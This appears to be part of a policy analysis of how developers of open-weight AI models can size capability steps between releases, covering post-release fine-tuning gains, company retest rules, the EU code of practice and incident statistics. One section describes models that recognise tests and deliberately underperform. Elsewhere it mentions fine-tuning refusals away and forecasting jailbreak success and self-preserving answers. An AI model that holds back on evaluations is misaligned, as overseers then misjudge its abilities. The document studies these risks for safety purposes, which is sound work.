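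Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, got a much larger improvement with far less effort. Using a single high-end chip for eight hours, they raised an open-weight model's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% in relative terms, which would take a model from solving half of them to solving at least 70%. The test set had only 36 challenges, taken from a competition for high-school students. The different starting points probably explain most of the gap between the two results. Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, while gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to act as an agent, which Wallace and colleagues give as a reason why more training helped so little. Others can improve a model more after release if its developer has done less to bring out its abilities.

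The gpt-oss study used small training sets and basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the study understates those models' worst-case capabilities and exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had over them. This weakens the comparison with existing open models but not the comparison with o3. More seriously, matching o3 shows little about how far a model is from being dangerous. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 may have been close to that level. The study also used the methods of August 2025, and any test before release is likewise limited to the methods of its time.

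Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026 and knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such testing a crucial step before an open release.

Thinking Machines then did a narrower version of this for Inkling, published on 15 July 2026, and Inkling-Small, published two weeks later. Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models gave no new help on these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, one of four outside organisations with early access, ran tests in the same domains and found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from models already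 available.

The company published no scores for the fine-tuning study and did not name the models it used for comparison, so a reader can't tell how close the result was. It also seems to have removed refusals without trying to add skill in the dangerous domains. In that case, the study measured ability Inkling already had and left most of the post-release gain untested. That may be enough for a developer behind the frontier, but a leading developer would need at least the design OpenAI used.

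### Carrying a measured gain to the next stage

Once model *n* is public, the developer can observe what pre-release studies have to guess. It can collect the strongest modified versions, run them on the tests it used before release, and compare:

*gain on model n = best score anyone has reached since release − developer's best score before release*

It can then add this gain to the tested score of model *n*+1 to estimate how far others will take that model.

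Some of the gain will be ability that the developer's testers missed. To find out how much, the developer can retest the original weights with more effort, using only methods that existed on release day. Any gain this reproduces was due to incomplete elicitation, and the rest came from improvements made after release.

Suppose the danger level is 60 points and model *n* scored 40 before release. A year later, the best public version scores 52, a rise of 12 points. The retest accounts for 5 of those points, so later methods added the other 7. The developer now tests model *n*+1 with everything anyone has learned from model *n*, and it scores 50. Adding the full 12 points would count some improvements twice, because this test already includes the methods people invented during the year. The developer should add 7 points for methods still to come, which gives 57.

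That is below the danger level, but only if the testers have found everything this time. If they have missed another 5 points, the model could reach 62. The developer can look for them by giving outside teams more time with the model before release.

The 7-point allowance also covers only one year. If people use model *n*+1 for two years and improvements continue at the same pace, the allowance should be 14 points, which would put the model past the danger level even if testing were perfect. The developer also won't see every modified version of model *n*. The people with the most dangerous versions have good reason to keep them private, so the measured gain is a minimum. Hosted fine-tuning lets the developer measure the gain earlier, but that measurement is just as incomplete.

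### When the stronger model gains more

Adding the gain measured on model *n* to model *n*+1 assumes that both models benefit equally. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools give a rough check of this assumption. The figures below come from the Inkling card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), which also list results for other companies' models.

| Smaller or earlier model | Gain from tools, in points | Larger or later model | Gain from tools, in points |
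|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 16.2 | Inkling | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | Kimi K2.6 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |

In three of the four families, the model on the right gained less than the one on the left, so assuming equal gains would have overestimated its improvement, which is the safer error. The two Inkling models gained almost the same amount, but they are a weak test because there was hardly a capability step between them. Without tools, Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling, despite having less than a third as many parameters.

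The agreement does not hold across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.7 points from tools, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gained 25.0. A developer releasing its first model therefore has no good substitute for the track record it lacks.

An exam is probably a favourable case, because a stronger model already knows more of what a search engine would tell it, so tools have less to add. On long tasks, the stronger model often gains more. Davidson and colleagues noted that step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools at all. AISI found that newer models turn extra computing into larger improvements. Over the past year, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete doubled about 60% more often with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the length at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months, the advantage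 from the larger budget nearly triples in a year. An allowance of 7x based on this year's model would then be too small for next year's, which might gain 20x.

Two models can also look equal until testers run them for longer. AISI reported that on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. Testers who compared the two on a small budget would have expected a larger one to help both equally.

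The developer can check whether an improvement helps larger models more by applying it to several of its own models. If a set of tools adds 3 points to a small model, 5 to a medium one and 7 to the current release, the next model will probably gain about 9, so an allowance of 7 is too low. The developer has to check each kind of improvement separately, because some may depend on model size more than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that training methods differ in this way, with some helping at every size and others showing their full benefit only in larger models.

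If model *n*+1 already exists, the developer can give it every public improvement made to model *n* and measure the result directly. The developer then has to estimate only the gain from methods not yet invented.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might perform worse than it would in real use, either because it avoids tasks that look dangerous or because it deliberately holds back. This is a form of incomplete elicitation. If the stronger model does it more, the tests will underestimate the capability step between stages.

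The evidence on whether larger models are better at recognising tests is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and concluded that this awareness rises predictably with size. It left out the Qwen family because the results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 and found no such pattern. It measured how well a simple classifier could detect awareness of a test from a model's internal activity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered as model size increased.

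These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it. But the disagreement means that a developer can't assume the effect stays constant from one stage to the next. In the worked example, if model *n* performed at its full ability and model *n*+1 held back 5 points, model *n*+1's true score would be 55 rather than 50, and the 7 points carried forward would take it to 62. The developer would see nothing unusual in its record from model *n*. When a model holds back, OpenAI's framework allows for either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or replacing the test score with a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

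## Turning the margins into a step limit: the 2x, 4x and 6x rules

Once a developer has an allowance for forecast error and another for post-release gain, it can turn them into a limit on its next capability step:

*largest step = distance to the danger level ÷ (extrapolation allowance × post-release allowance)*

Each term is a factor of effective compute, measured in the domain that defines the danger level. The distance is the gap between the current public model's tested capability and the danger level. The extrapolation allowance is how far the next model could plausibly exceed its forecast. The post-release allowance is how much other people could then improve that model, plus any ability the testers missed.

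Suppose the danger level is 30x away, the forecast could be too low by a factor of 2, and outsiders could add a factor of 3. The step limit is then 30 ÷ (2 × 3), or 5x. A model planned as a 5x step could turn out to be 10x ahead of the current one, and outsiders could then take it to the danger level of 30x.

If the developer has already trained the model, it can measure the step instead of forecasting it. If the tests are accurate, it no longer needs the extrapolation allowance, and the limit becomes 10x. The developer in this example would therefore plan a 5x step, but could still publish the model if tests showed an 8x step.

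A 2x extrapolation allowance requires good forecasts. In the earlier example with five models, scores rose 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so doubling compute adds only 3 points. The margin for a 4x step was 14 points, equivalent to a 25x increase in compute. Putting 25x into the formula gives a limit of 0.4x, so the forecast is too imprecise to support any planned step. With 20 models, the margin was 8 points, or 6.3x, which gives a limit of about 1.6x.

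The extrapolation allowance also grows with the step, so the developer has to check that the allowance it used is right for the step limit it calculated. If backtests support an allowance of 2x for a 3x step but 3x for a 5x step, then a 5x step could end at 45x (5 × 3 × 3), well past the danger level. If the right allowance for a 4x step is 2.5x, the limit is 4x, because 4 × 2.5 × 3 is 30.

The distance is also an estimate. On a test where scores rise slowly with compute, a one-point error in the score can change that estimate a lot, so the developer should use the low end of the estimated range.

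### Whether to multiply the allowances

Multiplying the allowances guards against both errors reaching their limits in the same release. If the errors are independent, that is unlikely, and the developer can combine them in quadrature instead. This means squaring the two logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root:

*combined allowance = 10^√((log₁₀ 2)² + (log₁₀ 3)²) ≈ 3.7*

The limit rises from 5x to about 8x. To see what the developer risks by taking the larger step, suppose each error has a 5% chance of exceeding its allowance and both errors are normally distributed on a log scale.

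| Step | Chance of crossing the danger level if the errors are independent | Chance if they always rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1% | 5% |
| 8x | 5% | 11% |

The errors are probably correlated. A new training method that makes a model better than forecast may also make it better at using tools and long runs, which outsiders will then exploit. The AI Security Institute's finding that newer models gain more from extra computing also supports this. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit for a 5% risk is about 6x.

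Quadrature also assumes that both allowances are errors that could fall on either side of an estimate. But people improve a model after its release and hardly ever make it less capable. The developer should therefore separate the gain it expects from its uncertainty about that gain. If it expects 2x and thinks the gain could be 1.5 times that, it should count the 2x in full and combine only the 1.5x with the forecast error in quadrature, which gives a limit of 6.7x.

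Multiplying is the better default for a decision to publish weights. Quadrature is defensible for planning a training run, because the developer will test the finished model before publishing it, and a mistake wastes money but doesn't compromise safety. It is also defensible for release if the developer has a long record showing that the two errors are unrelated, but no developer has published enough generations of models to establish that.

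### Rules for retesting, not for release

AI companies have published multiples of 2x, 4x and 6x to set when they test a model again, rather than to limit the step between releases. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. In the draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

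METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including the South Korean internet company Naver. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has "increased six times". Naver doesn't define a sixfold increase in performance, but says the amount of computing can serve as an indicator.

| Policy | Gain that triggers a retest | Time that triggers a retest | Buffer below the danger level |
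|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | – | – |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x or 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4x | 6 months of fine-tuning and other elicitation | No fixed figure |
| Naver, as quoted by METR | 6x | 3 months | – |

A retest interval limits how far a model can advance before its developer tests it again. If the developer finds a problem late, it can still recover while the weights are on its own machines. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model passed the next danger level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering it to new customers and add safeguards. A developer can't take these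 steps once people have downloaded the weights.

Before Anthropic deployed a model at its next danger level, outside experts would have to try to misuse the model and fail. Anthropic warned in its policy that this requirement might be "difficult or impossible" to meet if it released the weights.

A developer that borrows one of these multiples as a release step therefore has to multiply it by the other allowances. With 2x for forecast error and 3x for post-release gain, a 2x step requires a distance of at least 12x from the danger level. A 4x step requires at least 24x, and a 6x step at least 36x.

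The 2025 policy shows another reason not to copy a retest rule directly. Anthropic ran a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, which meant a gain of 4x or six months of accumulated elicitation methods. Below that threshold, the policy required no further testing unless the official in charge of it asked. If a developer of open-weight models followed this rule when the danger level was 10x away, it could publish a model that was 3.9x more capable after only automated tests. A 3x gain after release would then take the model to 11.7x, past the danger level.

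Anthropic's choice of baseline is worth copying, however. It measured the gain from the last fully assessed model rather than from the last release, so small steps would eventually trigger a full assessment. Three 1.8x steps multiply to 5.8x, so the third would trigger one. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could take 1.8x steps indefinitely without a full assessment.

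### Why the buffer must be at least as large as the interval

Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to trigger a warning before a model reached the danger level, and aimed for a 6x buffer. In the worst case, a model is tested just before it reaches the warning point. The test triggers no warning, training continues, and nobody tests the model again until it has gained another 4x. It was slightly more than 6x below the danger level at the first test, so it is about 1.5x below at the second.

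With an interval of 8x, the same model would be 1.3x past the danger level before the next test. The general rule is:

*distance left at the next test = buffer ÷ interval*

If this is less than 1, a model can cross the danger level between tests without ever giving a warning.

Anthropic said it had made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during testing. How long the remaining 1.5x lasts depends on the speed of the run. If compute accumulates at a steady rate, a run that reaches the test point after 60 days will have used 1.5 times as much compute after 90, which leaves 30 days for testing. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it should ideally finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

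Google set both the interval and the buffer at 6x in 2024, which left no such room. Its warning tests were to trigger before a model came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the danger level. This covers each kind of progress separately but not both at once. Suppose a model is just outside both limits and triggers no warning. Before the next test, it gains 6x from a larger training run and another 2x from better fine-tuning. The total gain is 12x, which puts the model at about twice the effective compute of the danger level.

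A 2x gain from three months of fine-tuning would be fast. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic split its estimate of 35x progress per year into 4.2x from more compute, 2.8x from more efficient algorithms and, informally, 3x from improvements after pretraining. At 3x per year, three months of such improvements would give about 1.32x. Even with this smaller gain, a 6x step would grow to 7.9x, and the model would still pass the danger level.

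At the average pace, the three sources together add only 2.4x in three months, so the gap matters mainly when a company moves to a much larger training run. That is also when a developer of open-weight models is likely to be planning its next stage. A developer can close the gap by multiplying the two kinds of gain together and retesting when the result reaches 6x, or by placing the warning at least 12x below the danger level.

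At the average rate of progress, Anthropic's 2023 design would have stayed just within its 6x buffer, because 4x times 1.3x is about 5.3x. It would have exceeded the buffer if fine-tuning had added 2x. By 2025, Anthropic had doubled the time between assessments to six months. Improvements after pretraining are worth about 1.7x over that period at the average rate, so a model could gain almost 7x before either trigger applied. That would have exceeded the old 6x buffer, which the company had already dropped.

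### What justified the numbers

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic explained why the buffer had to exceed the interval, but not why the interval was 4x. It noted that developers train models in discrete sizes, and that serious tests take a long time and probably require fine-tuning. These are reasons not to test constantly, but they would fit 3x or 5x equally well. Anthropic also suggested that higher levels of risk might call for tests every 2x, or for a larger buffer to allow for how fast elicitation improves.

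OpenAI wanted to test often enough to catch any "non-trivial capability change" and listed a doubling of effective compute as one occasion for testing. It gave no evidence that dangerous abilities change little over a smaller increase. Google said its warning tests would provide an adequate safety buffer, but it did not explain why 6x was adequate and only gave a rough conversion of 6x into model size.

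The multiples look like reasonable guesses that fit the size of a typical training run, though the companies may have had unpublished reasons for them. The best evidence for any of them came later, by coincidence, from fine-tuning forecasts that Snell and colleagues made in 2024. These worked about 4x ahead on two tests but only about 2x ahead on the other two, which supports 2x more strongly than 4x and does not support 6x.

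The time limits have a clearer history. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A developer that halves its step size may likewise end up with twice as many assessments, each too shallow to rule much out.

In the same revision, Anthropic removed the 6x buffer and a rule about how much compute to spend on elicitation. It wrote that the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". In place of the buffer, it required informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how models would score on the same tasks in the next round. These forecasts correspond closely to the two allowances in the step formula, except that the company did not have to state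 them as numbers or subtract them from anything.

The admission is fair, but it doesn't show that a developer needs no buffer. If nobody knows whether the right figure is 4x or 12x, a developer that publishes weights has a reason to choose 12x.

### Shorter steps near a threshold

A fixed interval works poorly close to the danger level. A 4x step is safe when a model is 100x below that level but reckless when it is only 2x below. Anthropic allowed for this in a footnote to its 2025 policy. If an assessment showed a model "just barely below the threshold", the official in charge could limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

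The footnote allowed the official to shorten the step but did not require it, and it gave no method for choosing the new limit. The step formula provides that method. For a hosted model, the post-release allowance can be smaller because the company still controls access. If the threshold is 3x away and the forecast could be too low by a factor of 1.5, training can continue for another 2x. For open weights with a 3x post-release allowance, the same distance leaves no room for further training.

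If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train any comparable or better model, defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute", until that security was in place. Its rules thus allowed a 4x gain between assessments when models were far from the threshold, left the limit to one person's discretion near it, and allowed no gain beyond it without the required security.

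Under the policy, if tests could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. The company expected that it might do this for a substantial period while models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets European and Californian law, reports that OpenAI has treated some models in the same way.

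### From multiples to judgement

By 2026, the three companies that had started with multiples of effective compute had stopped using them in this way. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly".

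Under Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, Google sets alert thresholds somewhat below each danger level. A model that reaches a threshold may reach the danger level before the next full assessment. The thresholds can be based on test results, expert opinion and other information. For a new version of an existing model, staff consider its origin, size, general benchmark scores and other factors to decide whether capability has increased materially. They then judge whether the increase could undermine the earlier case for safety.

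Google can adjust an alert threshold in either direction. If progress speeds up and the buffer no longer seems adequate, the company may lower the threshold or test more often. If a model reaches the threshold but still seems far from the danger level, the company may update the threshold instead of adding safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy allowed a similar correction, but under tighter conditions. If a model triggered a warning and the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could then replace the test if it had proved too conservative, which Anthropic defined as leaving a buffer of more than 6x. It had to update the published policy before resuming training. Google has no such number and does not require a pause before it moves the threshold. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

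Under its framework, Google can also release the weights of a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. Google normally recommends strong security against weight theft at these levels, but it may accept the risk of going without that security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A step limit calculated from a danger level would therefore not bind the company either.

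OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced the 2x trigger with phrases such as "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", according to extracts collected by METR. It also added a trigger for publishing the weights of an existing model, which can make the earlier assessment out of date even though the model's capability has not changed. OpenAI's newer framework, for European and Californian law, requires "appropriate safety margins", and OpenAI bases its conclusion on a holistic judgement of all the evidence.

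### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach, but companies that sign it have to explain their choices to a regulator. The code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to set, describe and justify trigger points for lighter tests, defined by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. The code does not specify how far apart these points should be.

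Before releasing a model, the company must decide whether the risks are acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The European Commission's list of what the margin must take into account closely matches the terms of the step formula. It includes capability improvements after the assessment (post-release gain), the failure of tests to bring out a model's full ability, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" (which a backtest measures), and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. With open weights, it is close to certain that people will get around them, so a developer should assume that the safeguards are gone.

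The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. A developer planning a series of releases could use the same forecast to choose its steps. The European Commission's examples of safety measures include staging access by not making a model's weights available for download at first.

If a model's risks become unacceptable, or foreseeably will soon, the company must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Some of these measures only work for hosted models, so a company that releases open weights has to consider before release whether the risks could later become unacceptable.

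Companies normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but the European Commission waives this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from independent testing and reports that the comparison rests partly on benchmark performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that a company does not have to publish summaries of its safety documents for such a model.

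In effect, the provision covers capability steps of about 1x. Saving effort makes sense when a new model can do no more than one that evaluators have already examined. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has a similar rule, according to METR. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below the danger level, G42 presumes that its own model is also below that level.

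Both rules depend on the benchmarks covering the dangerous ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, were close on a general index but performed very differently on a hard cyberattack. Small differences can also accumulate if a company compares each model with the last one that qualified. Five models, each 1.2x more capable than the one before, amount to a 2.5x step, so every comparison should be with a model that had a full assessment. A model that anyone can download may also be much more dangerous than a reference model with identical scores if the reference model is hosted with strong safeguards.

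### What a checkable limit is worth

The companies had good reasons to move away from fixed multiples. Estimates of effective compute vary with the test used, so a 4x limit can be strict in coding and lax in biology. Anthropic argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or turn out far too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. A fixed multiple also doesn't adjust to the pace of progress, whereas Google can tighten its alert thresholds when progress speeds up.

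Experience with the remaining numbers supports this. Anthropic still defines dramatic acceleration in AI research quantitatively, based on a doubling of the rate of progress. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An expert may also notice a jump in hacking ability that a rule based on a general index would miss. But outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a number. If a company promises a full assessment after every 4x gain and publishes the scores, a reviewer can calculate the gain and see whether the company kept its promise. If the company instead promises an assessment when it determines that a model is significantly more capable, it can skip the assessment without breaking its word. The people making that decision also know what the company would lose by delaying. Anthropic acknowledges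 part of this problem when it writes that developers may hold very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It responds by publishing its reasoning and working towards regular outside review. Its policy requires a full external review only when a report both covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

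Outside review can catch a poor judgement about a hosted model in time to act on it, even though the model may already be in use. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. A developer of open weights would have to wait for the review before releasing them.

Under the European code, a company has to file a report before releasing a model, describing its safety margins in detail and stating the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. Companies send these reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can therefore compare one model's margins with the next. Readers who see only a published summary may not be able to make that comparison.

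A developer can keep most of the flexibility and still give outsiders a limit to check. Before training starts, it can publish its estimated distance to the danger level, the two allowances and the tests behind them, and later revise any of these with a stated reason. In the 30x example, the finished model may be up to 10x more capable than the current one. If the model comes out at 15x and the developer then raises its estimate of the distance to 50x, the original estimate may really have been wrong. But outsiders can see that the developer changed it after learning that the model was over the limit, and they can ask for the evidence before the weights are public.

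## Deciding how long a stage lasts and how many stages are worth their cost

A step limit caps how much stronger the next model may be but doesn't determine how long the developer should wait before publishing it. Suppose a developer wants to eventually release weights 64x more capable than its current release, and observes each model for three months before publishing the next.

| Step | Releases needed | Time until the 64x model is public | Time for progress to cover one step, at 9x per year |
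|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 18 months | 3.8 months |
| 4x | 3 | 9 months | 7.6 months |
| 8x | 2 | 6 months | 11.4 months |

The last column uses the illustrative 9x yearly growth in Anthropic's policy. At that rate, the full 64x increase takes almost two years. A developer that trains each model only after releasing the last one would spend longer waiting for the next model than observing the current one, so three months of observation would not delay the next release. Observation would cause a delay if the stronger models already exist, as they did with GPT-2, or if progress speeds up. Anthropic describes a doubled rate of progress as growth of about 81x a year. At that rate, a 2x step would take less than two months, and a developer that observed each model for three months would fall further behind with each step.

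### What a quiet period rules out

A few months of observation can show what unexpected uses people find for a model, what tools they build around it, and how much they improve it. If nothing bad happens in that time, that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

The standard way to interpret an absence of incidents is the rule of three. If people use a model *N* times, independently, and no use causes an incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3/*N*. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

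*(1 − p)^N = 0.05*

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 uses without an incident, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000.

If a popular model causes no incidents, the upper bound on its incidents per use soon becomes very low, but over many uses even a low rate can produce several incidents. A million uses without an incident put the bound at three in a million, so the next million could bring three incidents without contradicting the evidence. Three months without an incident are likewise compatible with a rate of three incidents every three months, or 12 a year, however many people use the model. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once a decade, the developer would have to wait 30 years without one. An observation period is therefore useful for learning about harms common enough to occur several times within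 it, such as fraud, and about early signs of rarer ones.

With open weights, the developer can't apply the rule properly because it doesn't know *N*. It can count downloads from the main hosting sites, but one download may serve millions of queries or none. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source. If the developer learns of only a tenth of incidents, the bound rises tenfold, to 30/*N*.

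Incidents also surface late. If half of them take more than six months to surface, with the same chance of surfacing each month, only about 15% of the incidents in a three-month stage would have surfaced by its end. The true bound would then be more than six times what the rule gives. Doubling the stage to six months would make the evidence about 3.6 times stronger, because the early incidents would have longer to surface.

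The rule also assumes that every use carries the same risk, independent of other uses. According to Tse and colleagues, this assumption fails for open weights because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with few skills can then run directly. A lack of incidents before such a version appears is therefore poor evidence about the risk afterward.

Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes for direct monitoring, such as looking at how people abuse similar hosted models, checking modified versions posted publicly, and sharing incident reports between companies. These can reveal kinds of misuse the developer had not thought of, but not how many times the model has been used.

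Outside research can reveal a danger without anyone being harmed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A developer that pays for studies like this during a stage will probably learn more than one that waits for reports of harm.

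### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can also get more out of tests in which nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A jailbreak that fails 99 times in 100 still has a 1% success rate, and the highest rates in a sample of queries rise predictably as the sample grows. They converted each probability *p* to a score:

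*score = −ln(−ln p)*

The highest score expected among *n* queries rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of *n*. Researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to many more queries. For example, if the most effective of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the most effective of 1,000 works 1% of the time, the line predicts about 5% for the most effective of 10,000 and 13% for the most effective of 100,000.

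They tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability that the most effective of 90,000 would work, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests.

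This improves on the rule of three for a hosted model, since it can predict that a behaviour never seen in testing will appear in wide use. It helps less with open weights. Most of the forecasts concern how often a model will comply with requests it normally refuses, and an attacker who fine-tunes the refusals away no longer depends on those rare failures. A developer could try the method on a version without refusals, to forecast how often it will succeed at tasks it usually fails, though Jones and colleagues did not test that. They did forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, which could matter for any release.

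The method also assumes that queries in real use resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use new models in new ways. The method does not estimate how many people will try to do harm or how a stronger model will behave.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Suppose evidence of misuse takes six months to reach the developer, which publishes a model twice as capable every three months. When it decides on the next release, the newest model it has that evidence about is the one before its current release. The inference therefore has to stretch across 4x, even though every step is 2x. In general:

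*gap the evidence must cover = step^(evidence delay ÷ stage length)*

If the developer takes a 2x step every month and evidence still takes six months to arrive, the newest release is 64x beyond the last one the developer has evidence about. Making the steps smaller and the stages proportionally shorter doesn't reduce how far the developer has to extrapolate. A stage that ends before its evidence arrives costs as much as any other, but the evidence comes too late to inform the next step.

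The length of a stage should therefore depend on the slowest evidence the developer plans to rely on. If the developer can't wait six months for evidence of misuse, it should leave that evidence out of its case for release and take only as large a capability step as its tests can support. If stages overlap and three of the developer's models are in circulation when an incident surfaces, it may also be hard to tell which one the attacker used.

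A developer can do some of the waiting before it publishes the weights. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights last. Expert testing before publication can catch the flaws that show up quickly, but the developer still needs an observation period after publication to learn what strangers do with unmonitored copies.

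### What each extra stage costs

Running the tests is cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt at its simulated network The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts at $85 each would cost about $850, so running them at six stages instead of two would add about $3,400.

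These figures leave out the staff who design the tests, the experts who try to misuse the model, and the retraining needed to estimate the worst case. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with at least $1 million worth of computing. A developer that spent $1 million on that kind of study at each stage would pay $6 million for six stages and $2 million for two.

Delay is usually the bigger drawback of adding stages. People adapt open models to their own languages, subjects and private data, which they can't always do with a hosted model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counted 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These users go without a stronger model while its developer holds it back. If there are many small stages, they also have to decide at each one whether to redo their work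 on the new model.

The delay does less harm than the length of the series suggests, because people have the intermediate models in the meantime. One way to measure the harm is in doubling-months, where one doubling-month is one doubling of capability withheld for one month. In the 64x series with 2x steps, the public lacks six doublings for the first three months, five for the next three, and so on, for a total of 63 doubling-months. The total is 36 with 4x steps and 27 with 8x steps. The 2x series takes three times as long as the 8x series but adds up to only 2.3 times as many doubling-months.

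### Rivals that overtake the series

A developer's observation period effectively ends early if someone else publishes a stronger model. How soon this happens depends on how closely open models follow the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026. It defines an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

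Other estimates for general ability are similar. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. The actual gap may be larger, because developers can tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions.

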